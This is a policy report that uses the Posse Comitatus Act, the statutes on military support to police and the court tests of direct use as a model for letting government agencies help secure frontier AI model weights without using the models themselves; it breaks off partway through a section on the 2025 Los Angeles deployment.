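# The Posse Comitatus Act as a model for letting agencies protect AI systems without using them

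## What the Posse Comitatus Act forbids, and why it is compared with protecting AI

The Posse Comitatus Act, a United States criminal statute of 1878, bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Anyone who willfully uses troops in violation of the Act faces a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Later statutes let the armed forces lend equipment to civilian police, train them and share information with them, so a soldier may teach a police officer to operate a borrowed radar but may not make a resulting arrest.

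The arrangement addresses an old question of whether a body strong enough to protect something can be stopped from using it. James Madison called a standing army "dangerous, at the same time that it may be a necessary, provision". US District Judge Charles Breyer (2025) quotes this line in *Newsom v. Trump*, his ruling on the deployment of troops to Los Angeles.

The question now comes up again with the most capable AI models. The companies that train them, known as frontier developers, may not be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service alone, and the government agencies best placed to help could also use the models themselves. An assist-but-not-use rule would let an agency help protect a model but bar it from running, copying, altering or directing the model through that access. No published proposal seems to work out how such a rule compares with the Act, so the comparison in the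 later sections is this report's own.

### Soldiers in the posse

*Posse comitatus* is Latin for the power of the county. In British and American law, it means the group of people a sheriff calls out to suppress lawlessness, according to *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* from the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants Congress to tighten the act. Early Congresses gave federal marshals, the national counterpart of sheriffs, a similar power to summon help, and marshals interpreted that power to include summoning soldiers. A marshal who expected trouble could ask the nearest commander for men without going through the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018).

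This habit became legal doctrine through the enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which let owners obtain warrants for people who had escaped slavery into another state and let marshals call on bystanders to help enforce the warrants. In June 1851 a marshal in Chicago called in police and state militia to stop abolitionists from freeing a prisoner, then asked the Treasury to reimburse him for their wages. Attorney General Caleb Cushing went well beyond that claim in his 1854 opinion. The posse, he wrote, consisted of everyone in the district over fifteen, "including the military of all denominations", and soldiers remained part of it even when they came as organized units under their own officers. Two years later the government relied on his opinion to use troops in Kansas, in the conflict between pro-slavery and anti-slavery settlers. Some members of Congress saw this as taking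 sides and tried to forbid it, but they failed.

In theory, a soldier in a posse served under the marshal and could not start legal proceedings of his own. Troops whom the president sent against an insurrection, by contrast, took the place of civil authorities who could no longer act. During the railroad strikes of 1877, the general commanding federal troops in Pennsylvania argued that once a governor had asked for federal help, a state of war began, and the state's own officials had to give way to the military until order returned. President Rutherford Hayes seems to have accepted at least part of that argument. Presidents also sometimes blurred the two roles by sending troops against something close to an insurrection while telling them to act only when a civil official asked.

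### The end of Reconstruction, read two ways

After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the defeated Southern states during Reconstruction. They and other federal officials helped enforce the constitutional amendments that had abolished slavery and given Black men the vote. The Equal Justice Initiative notes that the federal presence also addressed the deadly violence Black Southerners faced every day. During the presidential election of 1876, soldiers stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana so that former slaves could vote. *The Origins of the Posse Comitatus*, an account on the site of the US Air Force's Air University, dates the use of soldiers at the polls to the beginning of the Republic, when troops kept drunks away and checked who was entitled to vote. But in 1876 the results in those three states were disputed, Rutherford B. Hayes won narrowly, and Southern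 Democrats began working to get the troops removed.

The Democratic House first attached a clause to the Army's funding bill that would have stopped the Army from supporting Republican state governments in the South. The Republican Senate refused it, and the session ended without an Army funding bill. Congress then funded the Army in a special session. In the next Army funding bill, the House included a section on the posse comitatus, which the Senate accepted with minor changes, and it became law on June 18, 1878. As first enacted, the section also forbade spending the bill's money on troops used in violation of it.

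Representative William Kimmel of Maryland, who introduced the measure, defended it on grounds of liberty. He told the House that sheriffs, marshals and revenue officers had been asking generals for troops, and that the generals had been supplying them. If this could happen in one district, he argued, it could happen in every district. A president might then appoint any "political miscreant" he liked to a minor revenue post, have him call for soldiers, provoke the resistance that would excuse force, and "in the name of order substitute his will for law".

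Breyer quotes that speech at length but concedes that such principles were not the Southern Democrats' only motive, or even their primary one. He calls the Act "in many ways a referendum" on Black voting rights in the South. *The Terrorist Next Door*, in Southern Changes, states more bluntly that Congress meant to prevent marshals from using the Army to protect the lives and rights of Black people. The Brennan Center also calls the law's origins ignominious, but it defends the principle, which it traces to the colonists' experience of British troops and to the Bill of Rights.

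Both readings seem right, and they are compatible. Kimmel had identified a real danger, and a version of it had already occurred in Kansas. Federal troops helped hold Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery, in Boston in 1854, and they guarded Black men's votes in 1876. A general ban ends both uses, and this one hurt the people the soldiers had been guarding. Anyone who borrows the design for another purpose faces the same difficulty, because a ban on use that looks neutral can still do the most harm to those who relied on that use.

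The ban also had the odd effect of ending only one of the two roles that soldiers used to play. They could no longer serve under a civilian officer, but they could still replace him under military command. In 1879 the governor of Nebraska asked for a company of troops to guard a court where a prominent outlaw was on trial, because he feared the rest of the gang would attempt a rescue. The Secretary of War refused because this would have been a posse of soldiers, which was now unlawful. If things got worse, the governor could apply to the president for troops under military command. The Senate Judiciary Committee later endorsed this reading, saying that Congress had meant to restrict marshals and their subordinates, not the president's use of the Army.

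Colonel William Winthrop, a military lawyer of the time, concluded that the Act was little more than an impediment, since the president could still invoke the Insurrection Act, which permits the use of troops at home in defined emergencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that other critics think the Act did harm, because people came to see troops under the Insurrection Act as an independent force imposing something like martial law. That criticism has some merit, because if a rule forbids help in ordinary times but allows it in emergencies, officials who want the help badly enough have a reason to call a situation an emergency.

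### The words of the offense

The Act is one sentence long. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2023), makes it a crime to willfully use any part of those five services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws", except in "cases and … circumstances expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress".

Older accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's, quote a version that names only the Army and the Air Force, because Congress did not add the other three services until December 2021. Before then, courts generally held that the Act alone did not cover the Navy or the Marines, but other legislation and Defense Department rules restricted them instead. The first draft, in 1878, would have covered naval forces too. Some commentators think the sponsors limited it to the Army because they were attaching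 it to an Army funding bill. The other amendments are minor. Congress moved the provision into the criminal code in 1956, ended an exemption for Alaska in 1959, and replaced the $10,000 ceiling on fines with the code's general scale in 1994.

The word "willfully" was a compromise. The Senate wanted to punish only "willful and knowing" violations, the House bill had no such limit, and nobody in the debate explained the word. Courts have interpreted it inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service thinks it unlikely that a court would convict for anything less than deliberate disregard of the law's requirements, which seems a fair guess. The line is blurry enough that many officials will honestly misjudge where help ends, and on that view they have probably not committed a crime.

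On a plain reading of the Act's phrase "uses any part," the offender is the person who puts the troops to work, such as the official who gives the order. It is less clear which forces are covered, because the Act does not define "part." The National Guard, the modern form of the state militias, counts when the president federalizes it, moving it from a governor's command to the president's own. It generally does not count while under a governor's command. The Coast Guard has its own policing powers from Congress and falls outside the ban.

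Government lawyers disagree about whether the restrictions cover civilian staff. The Defense Department applies them to its civilian employees and to contractors working in support of its components. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, considers that civilian employees are not part of the armed forces for this purpose. It takes the same view of soldiers who work under civilian command, at least if they have left the military chain of command. The government can therefore avoid a ban that applies to an organization by moving people out of it. An engineer can easily go on loan from one agency to another, so for AI it might be better to apply the ban to anyone who has the access, wherever they work.

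Most of the litigation is about what "execute the laws" means. The Congressional Research Service observes that, read literally, the phrase could cover delivering the mail. The members of Congress who complained in 1878 objected specifically to soldiers breaking up labor disputes, collecting taxes, serving warrants, and keeping order at the polls and in state legislatures. The words "or otherwise" look like a reply to Cushing, meant to stop anyone from evading the ban by describing soldiers as ordinary citizens doing their duty.

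Courts have since confined the phrase to tasks that normally belong to a civil body, or that soldiers carry out solely for the purposes of civilian government. When troops support the police, judges distinguish indirect assistance, which leaves the policing to civilians, from direct use, in which soldiers do the policing themselves. Courts have allowed the great majority of the help that defendants have challenged. The Brennan Center, which supports the Act's purpose, considers the distinction so vague that Congress should abolish it and bring indirect support under the Act. Its criticism is a difficulty for anyone who wants to copy the distinction.

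The meaning of "expressly authorized" has been disputed since the Act was passed. The House bill had no exception for constitutional powers, while the Senate wanted one for any constitutional authority, express or not. The two chambers settled on an exception that included the word "expressly", and each side's manager told his colleagues that their position had won. The Brennan Center holds that the Constitution does not expressly give the president power to use the military to execute the law, so the constitutional exception covers nothing. Early commentators argued that the word must be ignored, because otherwise the Act would unconstitutionally restrict the president's implied powers.

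In 2025 the Trump administration defended its use of troops in Los Angeles by claiming an implied power of this kind to protect federal property, personnel and functions. Breyer rejected the argument, citing the word "expressly" and the Supreme Court's refusal in 1952 to let President Truman seize the steel mills on a claim of inherent authority. Breyer's decision is a trial court ruling, and Mirasola (2025), in *The Lingering Uncertainty in Judge Breyer’s Newsom v. Trump Ruling*, thinks it leaves critical legal questions unanswered. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against the same deployment of the California Guard in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), but it ruled on the statute under which the president had called up the Guard, not on what the troops did once they arrived.

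Exceptions made by Congress cause less trouble in principle. On the more commonly accepted view, a statute creates an exception only if it refers specifically to some form of military assistance; a general instruction that federal agencies help with a task is not enough. Even so, the Brennan Center counts 26 statutes, including one about guano islands, that meet this standard.

### Why model weights raise the same problem

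A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Unlike stealing a machine, stealing weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also cannot recall the copy. The thief avoids the expense of training and can ignore the developer's limits on how the model is used.

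Foreign states are the hardest thieves to stop because their intelligence services can work on one target for years, and can recruit or threaten an employee if the network proves too difficult. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the nonprofit research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and compared four ways of improving security at AI developers. They judged that only mandatory standards enforced by a federal regulator would provide a high level of security and the ability to defend against nation-state threats. They rated voluntary cooperation between government and companies lowest for security, though it costs industry the least. These ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, and the researchers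 say the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI will become. Still, they plausibly suggest that competitive pressure may lead companies to underinvest in security if left alone.

Security assistance is government help in protecting a developer's model weights. Mitch and colleagues discuss sharing intelligence, setting standards, vetting personnel, and penetration testing, in which authorized experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. An agency could also supply a hardened data center. A company could arrange some of this itself, but it cannot buy a spy agency's knowledge of who is planning to steal from it.

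Agencies that help protect an AI model may also gain control over it. An agency tester who breaks all the way in reaches the weights a thief would want, and could copy them. An agency that vets staff gains influence over who may work on the model. If the weights sit in a government data center, officials already have custody of them. Preventing those officials from running the model for surveillance, or altering it for their own ends, then depends on a rule or a technical lock that somebody has to maintain. Mitch and colleagues rate their four approaches on security, likely compliance and the burden on industry. Official control over the model is a further drawback, and it could well be greatest where the protection is most thorough.

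Kimmel's fear applies fairly well to AI. He imagined a president who arranges for a minor officer to request troops and then keeps the power the request gave him. An agency could likewise warn a developer of an attack, accept an invitation to help, and keep its access after the attack has passed. The AI case is worse in one respect, because voters in 1876 could see the soldiers at the polls, while the public, and perhaps the developer, could not see a second copy of a model on a government server. It is easier in another, because much useful help requires no access to the weights. An agency can tell a company which hacking group is targeting it and how that group gets in.

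## What the armed forces may lend to the police

For a century after 1878, federal law barred soldiers from policing but gave little guidance about the help they could still offer. Congress supplied much of that guidance in 1981, after disagreements among judges about whether military help was legal had complicated several prosecutions.

### Wounded Knee and the law of 1981

In 1973, about 200 members of the American Indian Movement, a Native American protest group, seized the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota. The Attorney General advised President Nixon to send in troops, but military advisers opposed this, and about 350 federal officers went instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 82nd Airborne Division still prepared a reserve force of 1,000 and sent observers, and National Guard units provided surveillance aircraft and other equipment.

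Prosecutors later charged people involved in the siege with obstructing officers in the lawful performance of their duties. Because the charge required the officers' conduct to be lawful, the defense could argue that officers who relied on illegal military help did not meet that requirement. Rulings in the four cases from the siege conflicted on questions such as whether soldiers could maintain equipment the police had borrowed. Commanders could not be sure they were allowed to give technical advice or share the results of a reconnaissance flight.

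Congress responded by listing the kinds of help it permitted and setting some limits on them. The law gave both sides certainty, which would matter for AI too, since an agency's lawyers may block useful help if they cannot tell whether it is legal. The provisions now form chapter 15 of Title 10, the part of the federal code on the armed forces. Congress renumbered them in 2016, from § 371 onward to § 271 onward, so older cases cite different section numbers (U.S. Code, *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2023).

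### What each provision allows

The statutes are short, and most of the practical detail is in the Department of Defense's Instruction 3025.21, *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013). The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, last amended the Instruction in February 2019, according to a September 2026 copy of its official list, *DoW Issuances*.

**Information (§ 271).** The Secretary of Defense may give police any information that the forces collect "during the normal course of military training or operations" and that may bear on a crime. The U.S. Code's *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* also requires military planners to take police needs into account as far as practicable. A training flight can therefore follow a route that interests the police.

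The armed forces may not create a mission mainly to help the police, or fly training missions to routinely collect information on citizens. Before a 1967 march on the Pentagon, the Army had authorized a covert operation to infiltrate protest groups, and the committee report on the 1981 bill suggested that Congress did not mean to permit such intelligence work. The Department of Defense also forbids giving the police information they could not legally have obtained themselves. Without that rule, a police force could avoid the limits on its own searches by asking the Army to search instead.

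**Equipment and facilities (§ 272).** The U.S. Code's *Use of military equipment and facilities* lets the department make any equipment, spare parts, base or research facility available for law enforcement purposes, as long as other laws allow it. The section does not list any forbidden items. The Congressional Research Service points out that a tank is arguably "part of" the Army even when a police officer drives it, so lending it could violate the Posse Comitatus Act. The 1981 law removed most of the doubt about such lending.

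**Training and advice (§ 273).** Soldiers may train police to operate and maintain equipment and may give them expert advice. The training had to concern equipment supplied by the military until Congress dropped that condition in 1988. The Instruction rules out "large-scale or elaborate" training and allows military trainers only where cost or time makes using civilian ones impractical. A separate 1996 policy covers training in sniping, urban combat and close-quarters fighting, with exceptions made case by case.

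**Maintenance and operation (§ 274).** This provision comes closest to allowing use of the armed forces, since soldiers can operate the equipment themselves. It covers agencies that enforce particular laws, mainly on drugs, immigration, customs and terrorism. Military crews may track air and sea traffic, fly reconnaissance, and intercept vessels or aircraft coming from outside the country to tell them where to go. They may track vehicles on the ground only if they first detect them outside the border, and for no more than 25 miles inside it.

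Section 275 requires the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations ensuring that nothing done under the chapter involves a service member directly in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity", unless another law authorizes it. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Restriction on direct participation by military personnel* show that the 1981 text also listed the interdiction of vessels and aircraft, and that Congress removed those words in 1988. The Defense Department still kept interdiction on its own list of barred acts.

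That list is much longer than the statute's. It bars personnel from questioning witnesses, collecting evidence, controlling crowds or traffic, staffing checkpoints, working undercover, and following people or vehicles. They may not threaten force except to defend themselves or others nearby. They also may not test a suspect's evidence in a laboratory for a domestic investigation, unless the case has a military connection or the police declare in writing that they obtained the evidence by consent.

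The length of the list is a strength, because an officer can check a proposed task against it without interpreting the words "execute the laws". But the list depends on the department it limits. The Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2018) removed the parallel rules from the Code of Federal Regulations, the public collection of agency rules. The detailed limits now rest on an internal instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3025.21* (2013). The original version of the instruction would have expired in February 2023 unless renewed, but the amended text has no such deadline.

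**Readiness and payment (§§ 276 and 277).** The armed forces may not give support that would harm military preparedness. The agency that receives support must normally pay for it, but the Secretary can waive payment if the support is part of ordinary training or operations, or if it benefits the unit providing it about as much as training would. Information collected in normal operations is free.

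The waiver can cover a lot. Straight Arrow News' *DOD civilians can now aid DHS with ‘internal immigration enforcement,’ per memo* reports that a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lets the Pentagon's civilian employees help with border security and immigration enforcement. Whether the Department of Homeland Security pays for that help depends on a similar comparison with training. Although the Instruction applies to civilian employees in general, its bans on direct assistance cover them only if they work under a military officer's direct control.

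**Special cases (§§ 278 to 284).** Some of the remaining sections are administrative, and others cover particular dangers. Navy ships may support the Coast Guard against drug smugglers at sea. Congress added sections allowing military help with chemical and biological weapons in 1996 and with bombings of public places in 2015.

Section 284, which replaced a temporary 1990 counterdrug law in 2016, allows the most help. In cases involving drugs or transnational organized crime, the armed forces may repair borrowed equipment, transport police and their supplies, train police, build border roads and fences, set up command centers and computer networks, supply linguists and intelligence analysts, and conduct reconnaissance from the air or on the ground. The ban on direct participation still applies to this help, but the chapter's repayment rule does not, which gives a police agency a strong financial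 reason to find a drug connection in its case.

### A request for an aircraft and its crew

If a county sheriff asks for a military surveillance aircraft and people to fly it, the outcome depends heavily on what the sheriff wants to look for.

Instruction 3025.21 does not apply to a request for a military crew to help with counternarcotics work. If the request concerns smuggled goods or terrorism, it can go forward under § 274, provided that it comes from the head of an agency with power to enforce the relevant law. Section 274 does not cover a series of burglaries. The Secretary of Defense may still approve a crew for other purposes, but the crew may not directly assist in the police operation unless another law permits it.

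Lending the aircraft is a separate question from lending its crew. Federal agencies can borrow military equipment, but bodies outside the federal government, such as the sheriff's office, may have to lease it. The head of a military department or defense agency can approve a loan of ordinary equipment, but requests to borrow or lease arms, ammunition, combat vehicles, vessels and aircraft go to the Secretary.

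Before lending a crew, officials must decide that civilians could not reasonably do the job, given the cost and the time available. The crew must work where a confrontation between police and civilians is not reasonably likely. The head of a military department may approve a crew that only tracks air and sea traffic, after coordinating with the assistant secretary for homeland defense. Most other requests go through that assistant secretary to the Secretary of Defense. Subordinates must forward even the requests they oppose. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, gives a view on every request that reaches the Secretary.

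Officials judge the request by six criteria: legality, lethality, risk, cost, appropriateness and readiness. Even if they approve it, the crew may not follow a burglar's car, because surveillance of individuals and vehicles counts as direct assistance under the Instruction. Yet a crew working under § 274 may fly "aerial reconnaissance", and it is not obvious how that differs in flight from surveillance.

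In 1991 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that military crews could use infrared sensors to monitor private property for the police. It reasoned that Congress had used "search" in what is now § 275 to mean, at most, a search involving physical contact with people or their property. On that reading, a soldier may measure a barn's heat from above but may not open its door. This distinction suits a rule aimed at confrontations between soldiers and civilians, but it would suit AI badly because an official could copy a model's weights without touching anything or meeting anyone.

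The sheriff also has a cheaper option than borrowing an aircraft. Deputies may ride as observers on a training flight that the military has already scheduled, and the sheriff can ask for any relevant information the flight produces.

In these steps, several officials carefully examine the department's interests, asking what the flight will cost, whether the unit can spare the aircraft and whether the crew will stay within its role. But no outside body approves the request, and the Instruction sets out no separate procedure for checking the sheriff's account of the crime, even though that account determines which rules apply.

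Some of the help most relevant to AI does not go through the procedure. The Instruction excludes the Pentagon's intelligence and counterintelligence units when they give intelligence assistance to the police under their own rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that those rules let the units help investigate or prevent spying by foreign powers, and supply specialized equipment or experts when lives are in danger. The theft of model weights by a foreign state would probably count as foreign spying, so the list of barred acts might not apply to the agency best placed to help.

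### Waco and the claim about drugs

The financial advantage of a drug case became publicly controversial after the 1993 raid near Waco, Texas. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms suspected the Branch Davidians, a religious group living there, of making illegal machine guns. It asked the military for help and told officials that the group might also be running a methamphetamine laboratory. The request went through Joint Task Force Six, a military command that supported police in drug cases.

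The claim mattered because the temporary counterdrug law let the forces provide training without charging for it. The bureau had wanted more than training, including help with its plan for the raid. Army lawyers warned that this could draw soldiers into the operation, and the Special Forces team mainly limited its help to training agents at Fort Hood. Texas National Guard aircraft photographed the property with infrared sensors, and Guard helicopters flew in the raid. The Act did not cover the Guard because it was under state command.

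Four agents and six Branch Davidians died in the raid on February 28. A 51-day siege followed, and more than 70 people died when the buildings burned on April 19, after the FBI pumped in tear gas.

In 1996 the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's report, *Investigation into the Activities of Federal Law Enforcement Agencies toward the Branch Davidians*, concluded that the bureau had misrepresented the evidence of drugs to the military. As a result, the committee found, the bureau received some training from forces that would not otherwise have provided it, and did not have to pay. The committee's Republican majority wrote the report and Democrats dissented, so its judgment about deceit deserves some caution. But the committee also found that the soldiers had not violated the Posse Comitatus Act, although a violation would have been more damaging to the government. John Danforth,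 the special counsel who later investigated the end of the siege, likewise found no illegal use of the armed forces.

The lawyers' part in this is encouraging, because they saw that planning a raid differs from training for one and narrowed the help before it began. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cooperation with Civilian Law Enforcement Officials* (1986), the directive then in force, regulated what soldiers could do, but the military largely had to take the bureau's word for the facts that made their help available. A rule for AI would have the same weakness if an agency could gain access to a model by asserting a foreign threat that nobody else could check.

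### The death of Esequiel Hernández

Joint Task Force Six also arranged the mission that ended in the death of Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old American high school student, on May 20, 1997. Four camouflaged Marines were watching a suspected drug route for the Border Patrol near Redford, Texas, a village on the Rio Grande. Hernández was out with his family's goats and carried a .22 rifle. The Marines reported that he had fired toward them. They followed him for about twenty minutes, and then their leader, Corporal Clemente Banuelos, killed him with a single shot. Banuelos said Hernández had been raising his rifle to fire at another Marine.

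A Texas grand jury declined to indict Banuelos, and the federal government later settled with the family for $1.9 million. Major General John Coyne, who investigated for the Marine Corps, criticized the team's preparation. Its members had trained for combat, and brief extra instruction had not prepared them for work among civilians. In a 1998 report, Representative Lamar Smith, who chaired the House subcommittee on immigration, blamed failures in the Defense and Justice Departments.

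On paper this was indirect assistance. The Marines were to observe and report, leaving any arrest to the Border Patrol, and they had authority to defend themselves. The directive then in force already barred soldiers from the "surveillance or pursuit of individuals", but watching a stretch of riverbank could turn into following a particular young man within minutes. If the Border Patrol had used its own agents, or the Marines had only operated a remote sensor, he would not have met armed soldiers.

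The Pentagon suspended armed ground missions of this kind in 1997 and later required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense to approve any new ones. The change was sensible because it addressed the situations in which soldiers might use force, rather than only repeating that they should not police. For AI, the equivalent would be for an agency to help a developer without receiving a working copy of its model, wherever the task allows.

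### Surplus equipment

A separate program supplies equipment without soldiers. Under 10 U.S.C. § 2576a, the Pentagon may transfer surplus equipment to law enforcement agencies, which usually pay only for shipping and upkeep. Congress first authorized such transfers in 1990 for drug enforcement and extended them to policing in general in 1996. People usually call this the 1033 program, after the section of the 1996 act that created it.

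The program has transferred property that originally cost more than $7 billion, and more than 8,000 agencies have taken part. Much of the property is office furniture, clothing, tools and similar goods, so the dollar total makes the transfers seem more military than they are. The property also includes rifles and mine-resistant armored vehicles. The Pentagon keeps ownership of such sensitive items and can recall them.

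The Defense Department has not always controlled well who receives its equipment. *DOD Excess Property* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes how the office's investigators invented a federal agency and applied for equipment. They obtained more than 100 sensitive items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and simulated pipe bombs. If the department cannot tell whether an agency exists, it is unlikely to know much about how agencies use the equipment it lends.

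It is harder to establish whether the equipment changes the police, because departments may request more of it when their areas are already violent. To account for this, Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova used changes in national military spending in *Police Officer on the Frontline or a Soldier?* (2017). More spending eventually leaves more surplus, which should increase transfers most in counties that regularly receive them, regardless of local crime. Bove and Gavrilova estimated that a 10 percent increase in equipment aid reduced crime by 5.9 offenses per 100,000 people.

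In *Peacekeeping Force* (2017), Harris, Park, Bruce and colleagues used a comparable approach, based partly on the distance between counties and the depots that hold surplus. They found that tactical equipment reduced assaults on officers and complaints from citizens, with no increase in deaths of suspects.

A third study from that year suggested the opposite. *Militarization and Police Violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter, Welch and colleagues, 2017) compared transfers with later killings by police in the counties of Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire. Its model predicted 0.29 killings a year in a county that received nothing and 0.66 in one that received the most, an increase of about 129 percent. The study found a similar pattern in police killings of dogs, which dangerous suspects would not explain. But four states are a small sample, and counties that seek a lot of equipment may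 differ from others in ways the model could not capture.

Using newer and more detailed data, Gunderson, Cohen, Schiff and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the reduction in crime that earlier work had found (*Counterevidence of Crime-Reduction Effects from Federal Grants of Military Equipment to Local Police*). The earlier work had relied on county totals released by the Pentagon, which did not reliably show what individual police agencies held.

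Kenneth Lowande reached a similar result in *Police Demilitarization and Violent Crime* (2021). He assembled 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that most of the variation in military equipment came from sources that earlier studies had not observed. In 2015, an order by President Obama forced several hundred departments to return certain items, and Lowande compared the change in violent crime in those departments with the change in departments that kept similar equipment. If the equipment had been suppressing crime, violence should have risen faster in the departments that returned it. He found negligible or undetectable effects from returning the equipment on both violent crime and officer safety.

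His design is the most convincing of the five because the departments did not choose when to give up the equipment. But the recall covered 126 tracked armored vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and about 1,600 bayonets, few of which can have played much part in daily policing. Returning equipment that was rarely used may change nothing, even if receiving several hundred rifles changes a good deal.

The claim that surplus equipment reduces crime is therefore weak. The claim that it makes police more violent has not been tested as well, because the two studies from 2021 mainly concern crime and officer safety. But the reasons they give to doubt the county records should also lower confidence in the result on killings. Presidents have changed the policy without waiting for better evidence. Donald Trump lifted Obama's restrictions in 2017, Joe Biden imposed new ones in 2022, and Trump ordered an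 increase in transfers in April 2025.

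## How courts tell lawful help from direct use

The 1981 law settled much about what the armed forces may lend, but less about when help becomes policing. To decide that, courts still rely on tests that trial judges devised when they disagreed about the military's help at Wounded Knee in 1973.

### One siege and three tests

The Army lent the FBI and the Marshals Service armored personnel carriers and supplied ammunition, flares and other gear. Military mechanics serviced the vehicles. The Pentagon also sent Colonel Volney Warner, chief of staff of the 82nd Airborne Division, to report on whether troops were needed. He recommended against sending them, but he also advised the civilian officers on tactics and persuaded them to change their policy from shooting to kill to shooting to wound. The change may well have saved lives, so his advice is an awkward example of what a ban on military policing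 should prevent.

In *United States v. Jaramillo* (1974), Judge Warren Urbom acquitted the defendants of obstructing the officers at the siege. He gave less weight to the borrowed equipment than to the military personnel who came with it. He asked whether military personnel had pervaded the work of the civilian officers, and Warner's influence and the mechanics' work together left him with a reasonable doubt. He found only that the prosecution had failed to prove that the officers were acting lawfully, not that anyone had violated the Act.

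Judge Andrew Bogue took a narrower view of the Act in *United States v. Red Feather* (1975). He held that Congress had meant to stop the "direct active use" of soldiers, and he divided the help they might give into active and passive kinds. The active kinds were arresting people, searching them or their buildings, seizing evidence, investigating crimes, interviewing witnesses and pursuing fugitives. The passive kinds, which were therefore lawful, were giving tactical advice, drawing up contingency plans, delivering equipment, training police to use it, maintaining it and flying photographic missions. On that view, nearly everything Warner and the mechanics did was irrelevant to the defense.

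In *United States v. McArthur* (1975), Judge Bruce Van Sickle asked what the military had done to citizens. He thought the Act was aimed at military power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory in nature", meaning power that controls, forbids or compels what people do. Advice to a marshal does none of these things. Van Sickle convicted the defendants, and the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the convictions in 1976.

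Nine years later, the same court considered the siege again in *Bissonette v. Haig*, a civil suit by residents of the area against military officials, including Alexander Haig, who had been the Army's vice chief of staff. The residents alleged that the officials had sealed off the village with roadblocks and armed patrols. The court held that, if this was true, the residents had suffered an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment, because a military operation that the Act forbade had confined them. It used Van Sickle's test and added that the military power must actually control, forbid or compel something, so a threat of future harm was not enough. Judge Breyer later overstated the decision when he cited it as holding that the occupation violated the Act. The court was deciding whether the residents' allegations could go forward, and it had to assume that they were true.

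Courts have kept all three tests. The Congressional Research Service presents them as alternatives, so unless an exception applies, using soldiers is illegal if it meets any one of them. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lists the same three in *United States v. Dreyer* (2015). Breyer considers them essentially one test, which asks whether soldiers executed the law or actively helped to execute it, or whether their part was too indirect to count.

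Breyer's reading works for clear cases, but the tests can give different answers in less clear ones. Suppose a sheriff has surrounded a farmhouse where a burglar is hiding, and soldiers help in four ways. A mechanic repairs a borrowed truck. A colonel spends three weeks in the command post, advising on every decision. A military investigator interviews a neighbor who is glad to talk. A sentry spends an hour turning cars away from the road. The table applies each test to each soldier separately.

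| What the soldier does | Direct active use? | Pervades the civilian work? | Regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs a truck | No | No | No |
| Advises on every decision | No | Probably | No |
| Interviews a willing neighbor | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Turns cars away | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The colonel affects the siege more than the other three combined, but his role is likely to be unlawful only under Urbom's test. The investigator's interview is unlawful under Bogue's test, although it harms nobody. Under Van Sickle's test, only the sentry breaks the law, because he is the only soldier who gives a citizen an order.

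This kind of difference decided *United States v. Bacon* (1988), in which an Army investigator worked with a county sheriff's office on a drug investigation. Investigating crimes is on Bogue's list of active uses, but the Eleventh Circuit found no violation because a single investigator had not pervaded the work of the civilian officials. Anyone challenging military help therefore has a reason to argue for all three tests, and the government has a reason to argue that only the third matters.

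The choice of test would matter even more for AI. Van Sickle's test would not cover an official who copies a model's weights or runs the model on a government server, because neither act gives a citizen an order. Bogue's would work better, because it is based on what the helper does and can list forbidden acts such as copying or running a model. Urbom's would be useful against the slower danger that government engineers stay so long and advise on so much that the developer no longer really makes its own decisions. But it would not give engineers the clear rule they deserve, because nobody can say in advance how much advice is too much.

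### What the troops did in Los Angeles

Most cases under the Act have involved one investigator, one ship or one flight, but in 2025 a court had to apply the tests to thousands of troops.

Protests broke out in Los Angeles in early June 2025 after Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began a series of raids. Some protesters threw rocks, fireworks and a Molotov cocktail. President Trump federalized about 4,000 members of the California National Guard and sent about 700 Marines. Both forces served under a headquarters called Task Force 51. California sued. Breyer held a trial from August 11 to 13, 2025, on what the troops did after they arrived, and his findings are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025). Whether Trump could lawfully call up the Guard is a separate dispute, which the Ninth Circuit decided against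 him in October 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The Army's staff at first took the conventional view that Guard members could no longer enforce the law once the president federalized them. William Harrington, a deputy chief of staff who had taught a course covering the Act, said this at a briefing on June 7, and everyone present agreed. The task force's training slides listed twelve functions that the Act forbids.

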